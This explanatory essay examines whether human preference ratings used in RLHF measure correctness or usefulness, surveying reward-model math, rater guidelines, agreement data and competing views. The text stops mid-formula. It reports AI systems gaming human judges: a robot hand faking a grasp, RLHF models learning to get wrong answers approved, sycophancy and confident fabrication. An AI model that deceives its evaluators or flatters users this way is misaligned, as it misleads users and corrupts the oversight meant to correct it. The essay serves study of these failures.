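# Whether human preference ratings ever measured helpfulness or correctness

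## How comparison labels become a reward, and what measuring would require

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better, producing a comparison label. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels, train a second model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI, Anthropic, and the makers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen have all used this method.

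Models trained this way still give false answers that sound right, and they sometimes flatter the people they talk to. The labels may never have tracked truth and usefulness very well, or they may have tracked them well enough until developers intensively trained a model to score well on them. A case from robotics shows how hard it can be to tell which happened.

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping on video and fooled the raters. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

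The labels may have been unreliable from the start, or they may have become unreliable during training. The raters had too little to judge depth by, so they would presumably have misjudged a clip of a hovering hand even on the first day. But an untrained robot arm flails about, and in clips of flailing, a hand that looks closer to the object usually is closer. A rater going by looks would have been mostly right. On this second account, the labels were fine until training produced clips in which the hand appeared to grasp the object but didn't. OpenAI did not report how often raters misjudged depth in the early clips, so the episode doesn't show which account is correct. The white lines don't settle it either, because better depth cues would help in both cases.

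The raters may not have made a mistake by the terms of their job. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method behind the post and includes the instructions for some of its other tasks. Contractors were told to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only events they witnessed. A rater who thought the hovering hand was grasping the object was arguably following instructions like these.

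### From a prompt to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of the procedure for chat models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the procedure to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT.

A comparison label begins with a prompt, the text the model must respond to. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model. Customers had typed roughly four-fifths of them into a public test page, and the raters wrote the rest. A model then samples answers to each prompt. Two answers are enough for a comparison, but Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine. They then split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. To save money, they had most comparisons labeled by just one contractor each.

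The next step is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the model so that, as often as possible, the answer the rater chose gets a higher number than the other answer.

The last step trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 in OpenAI's case), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. No person labels anything at this stage. The quantity that the policy learns to maximise is roughly

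reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it would have given it before this training began. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting point, and β sets its size. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit overoptimization, which means pushing the score so far that true quality stops rising or falls.

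Any of these steps can fail even if the others work. Raters can mislabel answers, a reward model can mispredict what raters would have said, and a policy can find answers unlike anything the raters saw. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who built Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") data, report a reward model failure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their reward model strongly preferred a confident and subtly wrong account of US presidential elections to an honest admission of ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written the wrong answer themselves, while the reward model had trained only on text written by models, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar kind of text caused the error. The example doesn't show which answer the raters would have picked.

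### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to numbers, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose r_A is 2 and r_B is 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. With equal scores the prediction is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log(0.73), or 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is −log(0.27), or 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss across the raters' choices. Chess ratings work the same way, and Bai and colleagues state that a one-point difference in reward corresponds to about 174 points of Elo, the chess scale.

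The formula assumes that each answer has a single score, which holds for every rater and against every rival answer. Any disagreement between raters therefore counts as noise around a shared scale. If half the raters want a short answer and the other half want a long one, the best fit gives both answers the same score, as it would if every rater had been indifferent.

It also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in quality widens. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people misclick and lose attention even when the choice is easy. With that change, the predicted preference can't exceed 95%, however large the gap in score.

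The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction the same, so no point on the scale means "correct" or even "good". In practice, both answers in a comparison may be wrong, and *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in an online book on RLHF, points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of those shown.

Fitting a reward model to comparison labels doesn't involve checking whether the answers are true. If 73% of raters choose a fluent false answer over a clumsy true one, the best-fitting reward model scores the false answer one point higher, which correctly predicts the raters' preference. Hiring more raters averages out random mistakes, but an error that most raters share goes into the score. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on their helpfulness labels were very well calibrated, meaning that when the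 score gap implied a 73% preference for an answer, raters chose it about 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the models had learned what raters choose, but it doesn't show whether the raters chose well.

### The instructions to raters

Whether labels could have tracked truth depends in part on whether anybody asked raters to judge it.

OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors worked with the criteria helpful, truthful and harmless, and Ouyang and colleagues published the definitions used to grade the finished models. A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps solve the task. It should use clear language, answer the question the user meant to ask, and avoid rambling. A truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead, so a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise. For most tasks, truth and harmlessness came before helpfulness.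 A rater could put helpfulness first only if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task didn't involve something high-stakes such as medical or legal advice.

Those instructions applied to the final evaluation. When collecting training labels, OpenAI told raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explained that any other order would have required difficult design decisions, such as when a model should refuse, which they preferred to leave to later work. They also wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". So a rater who preferred a helpful answer with a factual slip to a drier, more accurate one may have been following the guideline. A later audit that counted many such labels as mistakes would overstate rater error, even though the falsehoods it found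 in the data were real.

OpenAI also told raters to reward epistemic humility. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this instruction was partly why InstructGPT hedged on questions with fairly clear answers, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic defined much less, largely letting raters decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. A rater chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more "helpful and honest" one. (For a separate harmlessness dataset, raters tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply.) Raters were therefore asked about honesty too, but they had no rule for trading it off against helpfulness, though Anthropic did tell them that "lying isn't helpful". In a page of expanded instructions, Anthropic warned raters that the model often made up facts, websites and statistics, and asked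 them to check specific claims. In one example, the model quoted a price for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, which it had no way to obtain, and Anthropic told raters never to reward such a reply.

Bai and colleagues did not expect raters to do much checking. Raters often preferred replies with broken web links, which one click would have revealed. The researchers chose which raters to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their written conversations were, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. They did not filter raters by the quality of their labels. They also thought other techniques might improve honesty more than human feedback alone. They had never relied on their data to measure truth, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed attempt to do so.

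A more recent guideline is much more demanding. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons that Nvidia built with more than 6,400 raters. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, or could declare neither answer valid. Each rater wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. Nvidia encouraged raters to check claims by searching the web and forbade them to use language models. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. These rules remove some of the obvious reasons a rater might miss a factual error. But the output is still one overall preference, and for code it also depended on whether the program had enough comments and followed an established style, so a rater's preference for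 a program doesn't establish that it runs.

It is hard to know how typical any of these guidelines is of the data behind current commercial models. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

People often conflate raters' labels with user feedback, which is a thumbs up or down, or a choice between two replies that a product occasionally shows its users. Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, collects something similar. Companies may train on such votes or only use them to compare models. Users have a real purpose, which paid raters usually lack, but they follow no guideline and nobody has asked them to look anything up. Findings about user feedback therefore don't apply to trained raters without further argument,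 or vice versa. Anthropic's set-up falls in between, because its raters were paid and instructed but judged replies to their own messages. Lambert notes an open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies. The worry is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

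### What a label might measure

The guidelines mix three things that need to be kept apart. A label might record what the rater likes, whether the answer is correct (true or working by some standard independent of the rater), or whether it is useful (actually advancing the user's purpose).

An employee might ask a chat model whether she can deduct the cost of her home office from her taxes. One answer says yes and gives neat steps for claiming the deduction, but it is wrong for someone in her position. Raters may well like it. A second answer quotes the relevant rule accurately but leaves her unable to tell whether it covers her, so it is correct but not very useful. A third doesn't answer the tax question but tells her exactly what to ask her payroll office, which gets her the right answer. A rater who sees only the text mostly has to guess whether each answer is correct for her and whether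 it would help her.

Ouyang and colleagues recognised part of the difficulty. Their raters had not written the customers' prompts, so they could misjudge what a user wanted. Anthropic's raters avoided that problem by writing their own prompts, but they invented many of their tasks just for the job, such as asking the model to rewrite a text in capital letters. Because those requests served no further purpose, the answers could not help the raters accomplish anything beyond the task itself.

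Correctness hardly matters for a large share of prompts. In OpenAI's data, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, and classification and question answering about 18%. For a request like a story about a bear at the beach, it is reasonable to measure what readers like, and there may be no better standard. The criticism that ratings never measured correctness therefore matters only for content that can be right or wrong: factual questions, code, mathematics, advice, and factual claims inside other kinds of writing.

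### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who build tests distinguish between the reliability and validity of a measurement. Reliability is how consistently it gives the same result across raters or occasions. Validity is whether it tracks what it is meant to measure. Ratings of the hovering robot hand could have been almost perfectly reliable with no validity, because ten raters watching the same clip might all have said that the hand had grasped the object, and said so again a week later.

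Low reliability limits validity, since a label that changes at random can't track anything closely, but high reliability doesn't guarantee validity. For example, Wang and colleagues report strong agreement after removing outlying judgments and the most disputed pairs, and the figure would be just as high if the remaining raters shared a blind spot. The usual quality check has the same limit. A company mixes in some pairs that its researchers have already judged and checks whether raters match those judgments, known as golden labels. A match shows only that the raters agree with the researchers, who may be wrong.

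Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. Someone who always reads it as "informative" will give the same label on every retest, so checking her consistency won't reveal that she and the other raters are judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labels measure what developers assume they do when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. They grant that many comparisons plausibly meet these conditions, particularly where one answer is clearly better.

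Ghafouri and colleagues treat a label as valid if it reflects a genuine preference. A label that accurately records what a person stably prefers would meet this standard even if the person preferred the false answer. Inferring that the preferred answer is correct or useful is therefore a separate step from inferring the preference from the label.

Validity also isn't a fixed property of a rater or a dataset. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong. They always catch a mistake in arithmetic but can only guess when the mistake is an invented citation. If 80 of the wrong answers contain bad arithmetic and 20 contain invented citations, the raters will pick the right answer about 90 times. If the proportions are reversed, the same raters, with the same skill and care, will pick it about 60 times. Raters who look up citations would do better on that second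 set. We therefore can't say how accurate human preference labels are without specifying which answers were compared and who compared them.

Developers have run into both kinds of dependence. Bai and colleagues attached two conditions to their calibration result. The reward model's scores would predict people's choices only if the raters represented those people well, and only for answers scoring within the tested range. Ouyang and colleagues checked the first condition in a limited way. Their reward models predicted the choices of raters from the training group 72.4% of the time, and those of raters left out of training 69.6%. The drop is small, but all the raters belonged to the same team and had read the same instructions, so we can infer little from it about how doctors or schoolchildren would have chosen.

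A reward model's dependence on which answers are compared can cause problems even when every label is right. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human raters with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, and gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training. An agent learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The comparisons covered only a beginner's clumsy play, and the reward model had learned only part of the true goal from them.

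This is one route to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure tends to lose its link to a goal once people use it as a target. School test scores may track learning reasonably well until schools start teaching to the test. In RLHF, the reward score built from comparison labels is the measure, and policy training makes it the target. But the law doesn't specify how strong the link was to begin with. A policy may break a link that held quite well over ordinary answers, or it may find and multiply an error that raters were already making in a few per cent of cases. We can't tell which happened by looking at the finished policy. Somebody has to compare the labels, as they stood before any training on them, with an independent standard of correctness or usefulness.

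## Four views of where the fault lies

People who agree that RLHF models give false or flattering answers often disagree about which step to blame. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys the whole method and finds problems at every step, which it groups under human feedback, the reward model and the policy. It classes a problem as tractable if developers could deal with it while still using RLHF, and as fundamental if a full solution would require another method.

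The survey doesn't estimate how much of the damage comes from each step, but other writers have said where they think the fault lies. Some think the labels rewarded answers for looking good from the start. Others think the labels were decent until training optimized for them too hard. Still others think it all depends on whether the rater could check the answer. Lambert thinks developers turn to preferences where no right answer exists, which would make it odd to ask whether the labels measured correctness.

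### Rewarding what looks right

A reward model learns what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of things that don't benefit them. A policy can therefore earn reward for anything people rate as good, whether or not it is. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental problem and point out that the usual test is poorly suited to revealing it. Developers rarely know the true reward, so they test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to rate the results. If raters make a mistake when labeling, they will probably repeat it in the test.

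DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, makes the most sweeping version of the charge. In one of his examples, a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 pm and admitted only when challenged that it had no access to the time. He argues that raters prefer complete, polished answers and mark down "I don't know", so the model learns to sound as if it knows. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike a lie, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. DeVilling concludes that RLHF creates a reward landscape where "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the reward pushes a model towards truth as such.

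DeVilling offers a philosophical argument and no new data about labels. Most of his evidence is the behaviour of finished models, which can't show whether the problem began with the raters. He also cites a comparison of chatbot and physician answers in which evaluators preferred the chatbot's for quality and empathy, but the researchers didn't separately assess accuracy. The comparison shows that people can form a preference without anyone establishing which answer is more accurate, but not that they preferred the less accurate one.

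Taken literally, the claim about gradients is also too strong. If raters choose a true answer over a false one just 60% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry score for the true answer is about 0.4 points higher, so there is some push towards truth if the reward model can tell the two kinds of answer apart. For there to be no push at all, raters would have to choose the true answer exactly 50% of the time. DeVilling could make the weaker and much more plausible claim that true answers win only when they also have the other qualities raters like. That would still be a problem whenever the more polished answer is false.

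DeVilling's proposed remedy, that developers train raters to penalise unjustified claims and reward appropriate uncertainty, raises a different difficulty. If that would work, the fault lies in what developers ask raters to do, not in comparison labels as such. InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball and the pumpkin suggests that such instructions have an effect, though not always the intended one.

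The case against the labels may be stronger for usefulness than for truth. Casper and colleagues give an example in which an action of type A is always worth 1 and raters always recognise this. An action of type B can be worth 10, but raters see this in only 40% of cases and count it as worth 0 in the rest. Raters will choose A over B 60% of the time, so a reward model trained on their choices will score A higher, even though B is worth far more on average. A comparison label records which answer won but not by how much, so many small wins can outweigh fewer, much larger losses. In a chat model, B might be a warning about a drug interaction that most raters skim past. This can happen without any rater being fooled by a false statement.

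Sycophancy may be a less clear example of raters rewarding the wrong thing than it seems, even though people presumably enjoy hearing that they are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines whether people chose the answer that more strongly validated the user's claim in three sets of human comparisons. They often did in Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of the public voting site Arena) and in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, but in the third set, Community Alignment, they often chose the less validating answer. Their choices also depended on what the user had claimed and whether the claim was valid. The researchers conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because raters generally prefer agreement.

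They also suggest how flattery could emerge even if every label is correct. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters who favour agreement will usually favour the correct answer. A reward model trained on those labels may still learn that agreeing with the user is good in general, and the mistake would lie in that generalisation.

Writers on AI alignment often describe the problem as one of selection. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online discussion of whether rater bias could be catastrophic, describes feedback schemes like RLHF as having "adverse selection" for outputs that look good to the human. The term comes from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy tend to be the worst risks. In RLHF, the highest-rated answers will include those whose faults raters are worst at spotting. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* goes further and calls human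 judgment itself brittle, citing as part of its evidence that its author once thought RLHF was a fairly good solution.

The selection argument is good, but it depends on someone doing the selecting. It explains how a rare error could become common during training, and it is compatible with raters having judged most of the original answers correctly. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more radical doubt by asking whether labels record preferences at all. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) suggests the same doubt, reporting that raters failed to notice when experimenters swapped their choices.

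### Good labels under too much pressure

According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, optimizing a policy against a reward model tends to improve performance on the true objective early in training and then reduce it. This early improvement is the main argument for the labels, because quality would have no reason to rise at first if raters had been rewarding something unrelated to it.

A made-up example shows how fixed preferences can produce both the rise and the fall. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 70% of the time, an obviously wrong one 27% of the time and a convincingly wrong one 3% of the time. Raters like convincingly wrong answers best, then correct ones, then obviously wrong ones. When they compare a correct answer with a wrong one, they therefore choose the correct one nine times in ten.

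Suppose a developer draws several answers and keeps the one that scores highest on a reward model that scores answers as the raters would. This is best-of-n, a light form of optimization. With four draws, the chosen answer is correct 88% of the time, up from 70%. With 50 draws, more than three-quarters of batches contain a convincing falsehood, and the chosen answer is correct 22% of the time.

A defender of the labels can point to the 90% accuracy and the gain at four draws. A critic can reply that the raters were wrong about the convincing falsehoods from the start. Both are right about this example, so they disagree about how common such errors are among ordinary answers. If the rate is 3%, it seems fair to say the labels were a decent measure that training then made unreliable, but not if it is 30%.

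In another version of this view, the raters make no relevant mistakes. Casper and colleagues note that a reward model can go wrong even when its training data is correctly labeled, because many different scoring rules fit the same labels. For example, if the starting model's confident answers are usually correct, a reward model may learn to reward confidence, and the policy can then score well with confident answers that are wrong.

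One result from the InstructGPT experiments fits this version. Ouyang and colleagues varied β, the size of the drift penalty, and had people score the resulting answers. Scores were best when β was about 0.01 or 0.02. They were poor when β was 2, which leaves the policy little room to change, and when it was 0, which lets the policy optimize the reward model's score with no penalty for drifting. Since raters disliked the answers produced without a penalty, the reward model had diverged from their judgment, and we can't blame this failure on raters preferring bad answers.

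Ouyang and colleagues also tested directly whether their models' answers were true. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that tend to draw out common misconceptions. Specially trained models graded whether each answer was true and whether it was both true and informative. The second measure is more useful because a model can avoid saying anything false by replying "I have no comment" to every question.

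Before using any comparison labels, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, which are example answers written by contractors. The difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT therefore combines the effects of demonstrations and comparisons. To isolate the effect of comparisons, we need to compare InstructGPT with the model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The figures below show the percentage of the largest models' answers that were both true and informative. For the final InstructGPT models, OpenAI mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning to keep them from losing other skills.

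| Model | Prompt with sample questions and answers | Prompt with an instruction to abstain unless certain | Prompt with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25 | 23 | 24 |
| Demonstrations only | 27 | 26 | 21 |
| Demonstrations, then RLHF | 75 | 38 | 59 |
| InstructGPT (RLHF with original text mixed in) | 69 | 49 | 32 |

With the first prompt, demonstrations made almost no difference, and nearly all of the gain came from the step that used comparison labels. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the labels were unrelated to truth. The gains with the other prompts are smaller but in the same direction.

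On truth alone, InstructGPT did worse than the demonstration-only model with the third prompt: 61% of its answers were true, compared with 85%. The demonstration-only model evidently avoided falsehoods mostly by giving uninformative replies, so a user might still prefer InstructGPT. The smallest InstructGPT model was also slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Ouyang and colleagues also measured how often models invented facts. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, such as summarizing an article, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time. But the model trained only on demonstrations made things up less often than InstructGPT. The step that used comparison labels therefore seems to have increased invention, so the drop from GPT-3's rate isn't evidence that those labels reduced it. Raters still preferred InstructGPT's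 answers overall, even though OpenAI had told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in this final evaluation.

These results are measurements of trained policies, so they are only indirect evidence about the labels. The TruthfulQA gains make it very likely that the reward was higher, on average, for true answers to questions of this kind. They don't show that raters had noticed which answers were true. Raters may have liked a sober, explanatory style, and GPT-3 may have been more accurate when writing in that style. In that case, DeVilling's weaker claim, that truth gets rewarded only as a by-product, could still be right.

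A rater can look up whether coughing stops a heart attack, and many would already know, so success on such questions is weak evidence of success on proofs or diagnoses. OpenAI also used a penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point, so the results show only that moderate optimization can help.

Some of OpenAI's other tests had less encouraging results. On SQuAD, a reading test with known answers, the largest model scored 64 before any of this training, 58 after demonstrations and 44 after RLHF. Mixing in the original training text brought the score back up to 60. The test compares the words in an answer with those in a reference, so a correct but wordy reply loses points, and the fall can't be read simply as a rise in wrong answers. The recovery also suggests that the model had partly lost a skill, which can happen without any error in the labels.

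A claim that the true objective improves at first should specify that objective. In his slides on over-optimization, Lambert describes the true goal as "actual user satisfaction" and calls the divergence from it a problem of measurement, not generalization. Labels could predict satisfaction very well and still favour falsehoods that satisfy people.

### What the rater could check

A third group of writers thinks that raters judge well when they can see whether an answer is right and badly when they can't, and that training increases the difference. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a gap between what is correct and what looks correct to people, which becomes a bigger problem as tasks get more complex. The researchers trained a model with a reward based on Chatbot Arena votes and tested it on QuALITY, a difficult question-answering dataset. After RLHF, the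 model was better at getting human evaluators to approve its incorrect answers. The view predicts this for hard questions, but the result concerns a trained policy and doesn't show how accurate the votes were.

Scott Emmons, a researcher who has studied the problem mathematically, makes the idea more precise in the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (AXRP, 2024). People reward what they believe happened, and their beliefs depend on what they can observe. An idealized RLHF policy therefore maximizes the reward that the human estimates from those observations. Emmons compares this policy with the one that is best by the true reward. He calls it inflation when the human overestimates the RLHF policy's reward by more than the other policy's. If the RLHF policy also looks better to the human, he and his co-authors call the result deceptive inflation.

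Suppose one answer is worth 8 to the user and a rater scores it 8, while another is worth 5 but the rater scores it 9. Training on these scores favors the second answer, which raises the apparent value by 1, lowers the true value by 3, and increases the rater's overestimate from 0 to 4. A rater who could observe everything relevant would have scored the second answer 5, and training would have favored the first.

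This account explains how RLHF can work well on TruthfulQA and badly elsewhere. It also makes sense of a distinction in the survey by Casper and colleagues, who list limited observation as tractable but the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental. Developers can give raters another camera angle or a search engine, but a person with all the relevant information and plenty of time may still miss the flaw in a long argument. In one experiment the survey cites, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

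Many people who are otherwise sympathetic to RLHF hold a similar view. In the forum thread *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment*, one contributor guesses that the method solves 80% of the problem of giving an AI system the right objective, but leaves out tasks beyond human supervision. Separating tasks that humans can supervise from those they can't is sensible, and researchers could test this division by measuring how accurate raters are at different levels of difficulty.

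A weakness of this view is that "could check" is easy to redefine. Bai and colleagues' raters could have caught broken links with one click, and evidently many of them didn't. Casper and colleagues rightly suggest that raters who lack time or attention can, in practice, lack information. But if we count every unchecked claim as uncheckable, no result could count against the view. To test it, researchers have to decide which tasks are checkable, and with what time and tools, before they look at the raters' mistakes. If raters miss many errors they could easily have found, that would be evidence for the harsher view that they were rewarding appearances all along.

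Training can also fail on hard questions without any bad labels. OpenAI generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, which was sensible but probably left difficult technical prompts underrepresented in the comparisons. The reinforcement-learning stage used customers' prompts and needed no raters, so no prompts were skipped there for that reason. The reward model may therefore have had to score answers to hard questions by extrapolating from easier ones. A policy could then learn to give confident but unfounded answers about organic chemistry even if no rater had ever mislabeled an answer on the subject.

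Defenders of this view also need to explain how training enlarges the gap. The selection argument is an informal explanation, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which a bias in preference data leads to a larger change in behaviour.

### When there is no right answer

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert rejects the framing that the other views share. He says that other kinds of post-training have a standard of correctness, such as the right answer to a maths problem or whether a program passes its tests, while developers use preferences "when there is no right answer". His opening example is a pair of poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o. We can ask which poem people like, but there is no fact about which is correct. Slides for a Stanford course on learning from human feedback give a similar reason for going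 beyond demonstrations, which is that open-ended creative tasks have no right answer.

Lambert also doubts that preferences can measure any one thing. A reward model has to compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into a single number, along with the effects of the rater's culture and the interface. Economists can represent a person's preferences with one number if those preferences meet certain conditions, such as consistency, but Lambert thinks the preferences used in RLHF meet essentially none of these conditions. On this view, we should expect a weak relationship between labels and correctness, and not consider it a defect in the labels, because nobody designed them to measure correctness.

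But developers didn't collect labels only on poems. OpenAI's training and validation prompts for the InstructGPT reward model included 6,262 open questions and 1,398 questions about a supplied text, together about 15% of the total. OpenAI also marked 19% of the training prompts as closed-domain, meaning that the answer should stick to the information given. An answer to one of those prompts can plainly be wrong. Nvidia required raters of science and code to have relevant expertise, which would have little point if nothing about the answers could be right or wrong.

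Lambert's own examples don't all fit his description. He lists "Which explanation is clearer?" among the questions that have no right answer, but the clearer of two explanations can be false. His example of a ranking uses a question about the capital of France, and the rater prefers a reply that adds "the capital since 987" over one that just says "Paris". Both name the right city, but the preferred reply contains a date that the rater would probably have to look up. Preferring the more detailed reply therefore rewards an extra factual claim, whether or not anyone checked it.

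*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, partly tests whether preferences divide neatly into matters of taste and everything else. The researchers split a carefully labeled set of human preferences into "objective" ones, whose labels were uncontroversial, and "subjective" ones, whose labels could be disputed. People working without language-model tools agreed with the original labels 81% of the time on the objective set and 76% on the subjective set. The difference is in the direction Lambert would expect, but it is only five percentage points. These figures measure agreement rather than correctness, because an "objective" label was not necessarily a verified one. Still, the two sets don't seem to divide into questions with plain answers and matters of pure taste.

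The lecture works better as advice about when to use preferences. Lambert notes that developers can build maths comparisons automatically by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, and that in such narrow domains these pairs can work better than pairs based on judgments of quality. He also acknowledges that RLHF's purpose has drifted from aligning models with human preferences towards making them effective. If so, it is reasonable to ask whether the labels suited the newer purpose, and his objection excludes only creative writing from that question.

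### What each view predicts

Nearly all of these views predict that a model will behave badly at the end of training, so bad behavior then is weak evidence for any of them. They differ more in what they predict about answers from a model not yet trained on the labels. Those predictions are hard to test when a dataset also includes answers from later models. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT involved answers from demonstration-trained models, but some used answers from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues warn that when developers collect new labels on answers from such policies, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the data and those it underrates disappear. A fair test therefore has to record which model wrote each answer.

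The table describes answers that can be right or wrong. Lambert doesn't make detailed predictions about these, so the last row gives what seems to follow from his position.

| View | Answers before training on the labels | Light optimization | Heavy optimization | Tasks raters can't check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters rewarded appearance all along | Raters often choose a wrong answer that looks better, even on easy questions | Answers look better, and any gain in correctness is a by-product | Answers look better still while correctness stalls or falls | Labels are poor, as they are elsewhere |
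| The labels were fair until training pushed too far | Raters mostly choose the better answer | Correctness and usefulness improve | Both fall as the policy produces unfamiliar answers | Labels are no worse than elsewhere until heavy training |
| Raters judged well only where they could check | Accuracy is high on checkable tasks and low on others | Correctness improves mainly on checkable tasks | Wrong answers become more convincing, mainly on hard tasks | Labels are poor before any training, and training adds to the harm |
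| Preferences are for questions with no right answer | Labels follow taste and have no dependable link to correctness | People like the answers more, and correctness may go either way | Features people like become exaggerated | Known answers or automatic tests work better, where they exist |

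## What disagreement and inconsistency among raters show

Developers publish rater agreement, which is easier to measure, more often than they check early labels against known right answers. Rater agreement is how often two people who judge the same pair of answers make the same choice. It measures the labels' reliability, which limits how closely any one label could match the truth.

### How often raters agree

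Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI published unusually full figures on rater agreement in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project in which raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes the agreement rates for InstructGPT and for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data automatically, includes a check in which people compared answers to 300 prompts. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu had 50 people recruited online re-judge pairs from HH-RLHF.

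| Answers | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries from a single model | Raters and researchers | 77% (±2) |
| Summaries from a single model | Researchers and other researchers | 73% (±4) |
| Summaries for training the reward model | Raters and other raters | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Raters and other raters | 72.6% (±1.5) |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |
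| HH-RLHF, judged again | New participants and the original labels | 56.1% |
| TaP | Raters and other raters, with a tie option | nearly 80% |

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Chance agreement was lower in TaP, where raters could also declare a tie. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that researchers and raters agreed on only 38% of Reddit summaries, but they were picking the best of several, so chance agreement was below half there too.

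In OpenAI's summary project, raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, so carelessness among contractors probably doesn't explain the disagreement. But Stiennon and colleagues kept only raters who agreed with them often enough, and gave those raters feedback, office hours and a shared chat room. This would raise agreement whether or not the researchers were right. Anthropic did much less of this, which may explain part of the gap between OpenAI's 77% agreement and Anthropic's 63%, although judging open-ended conversation is also a different task.

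The agreement rate also depends on how hard the pairs are to compare. For the summaries, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose every pair has a right label, and two raters each match it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

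P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

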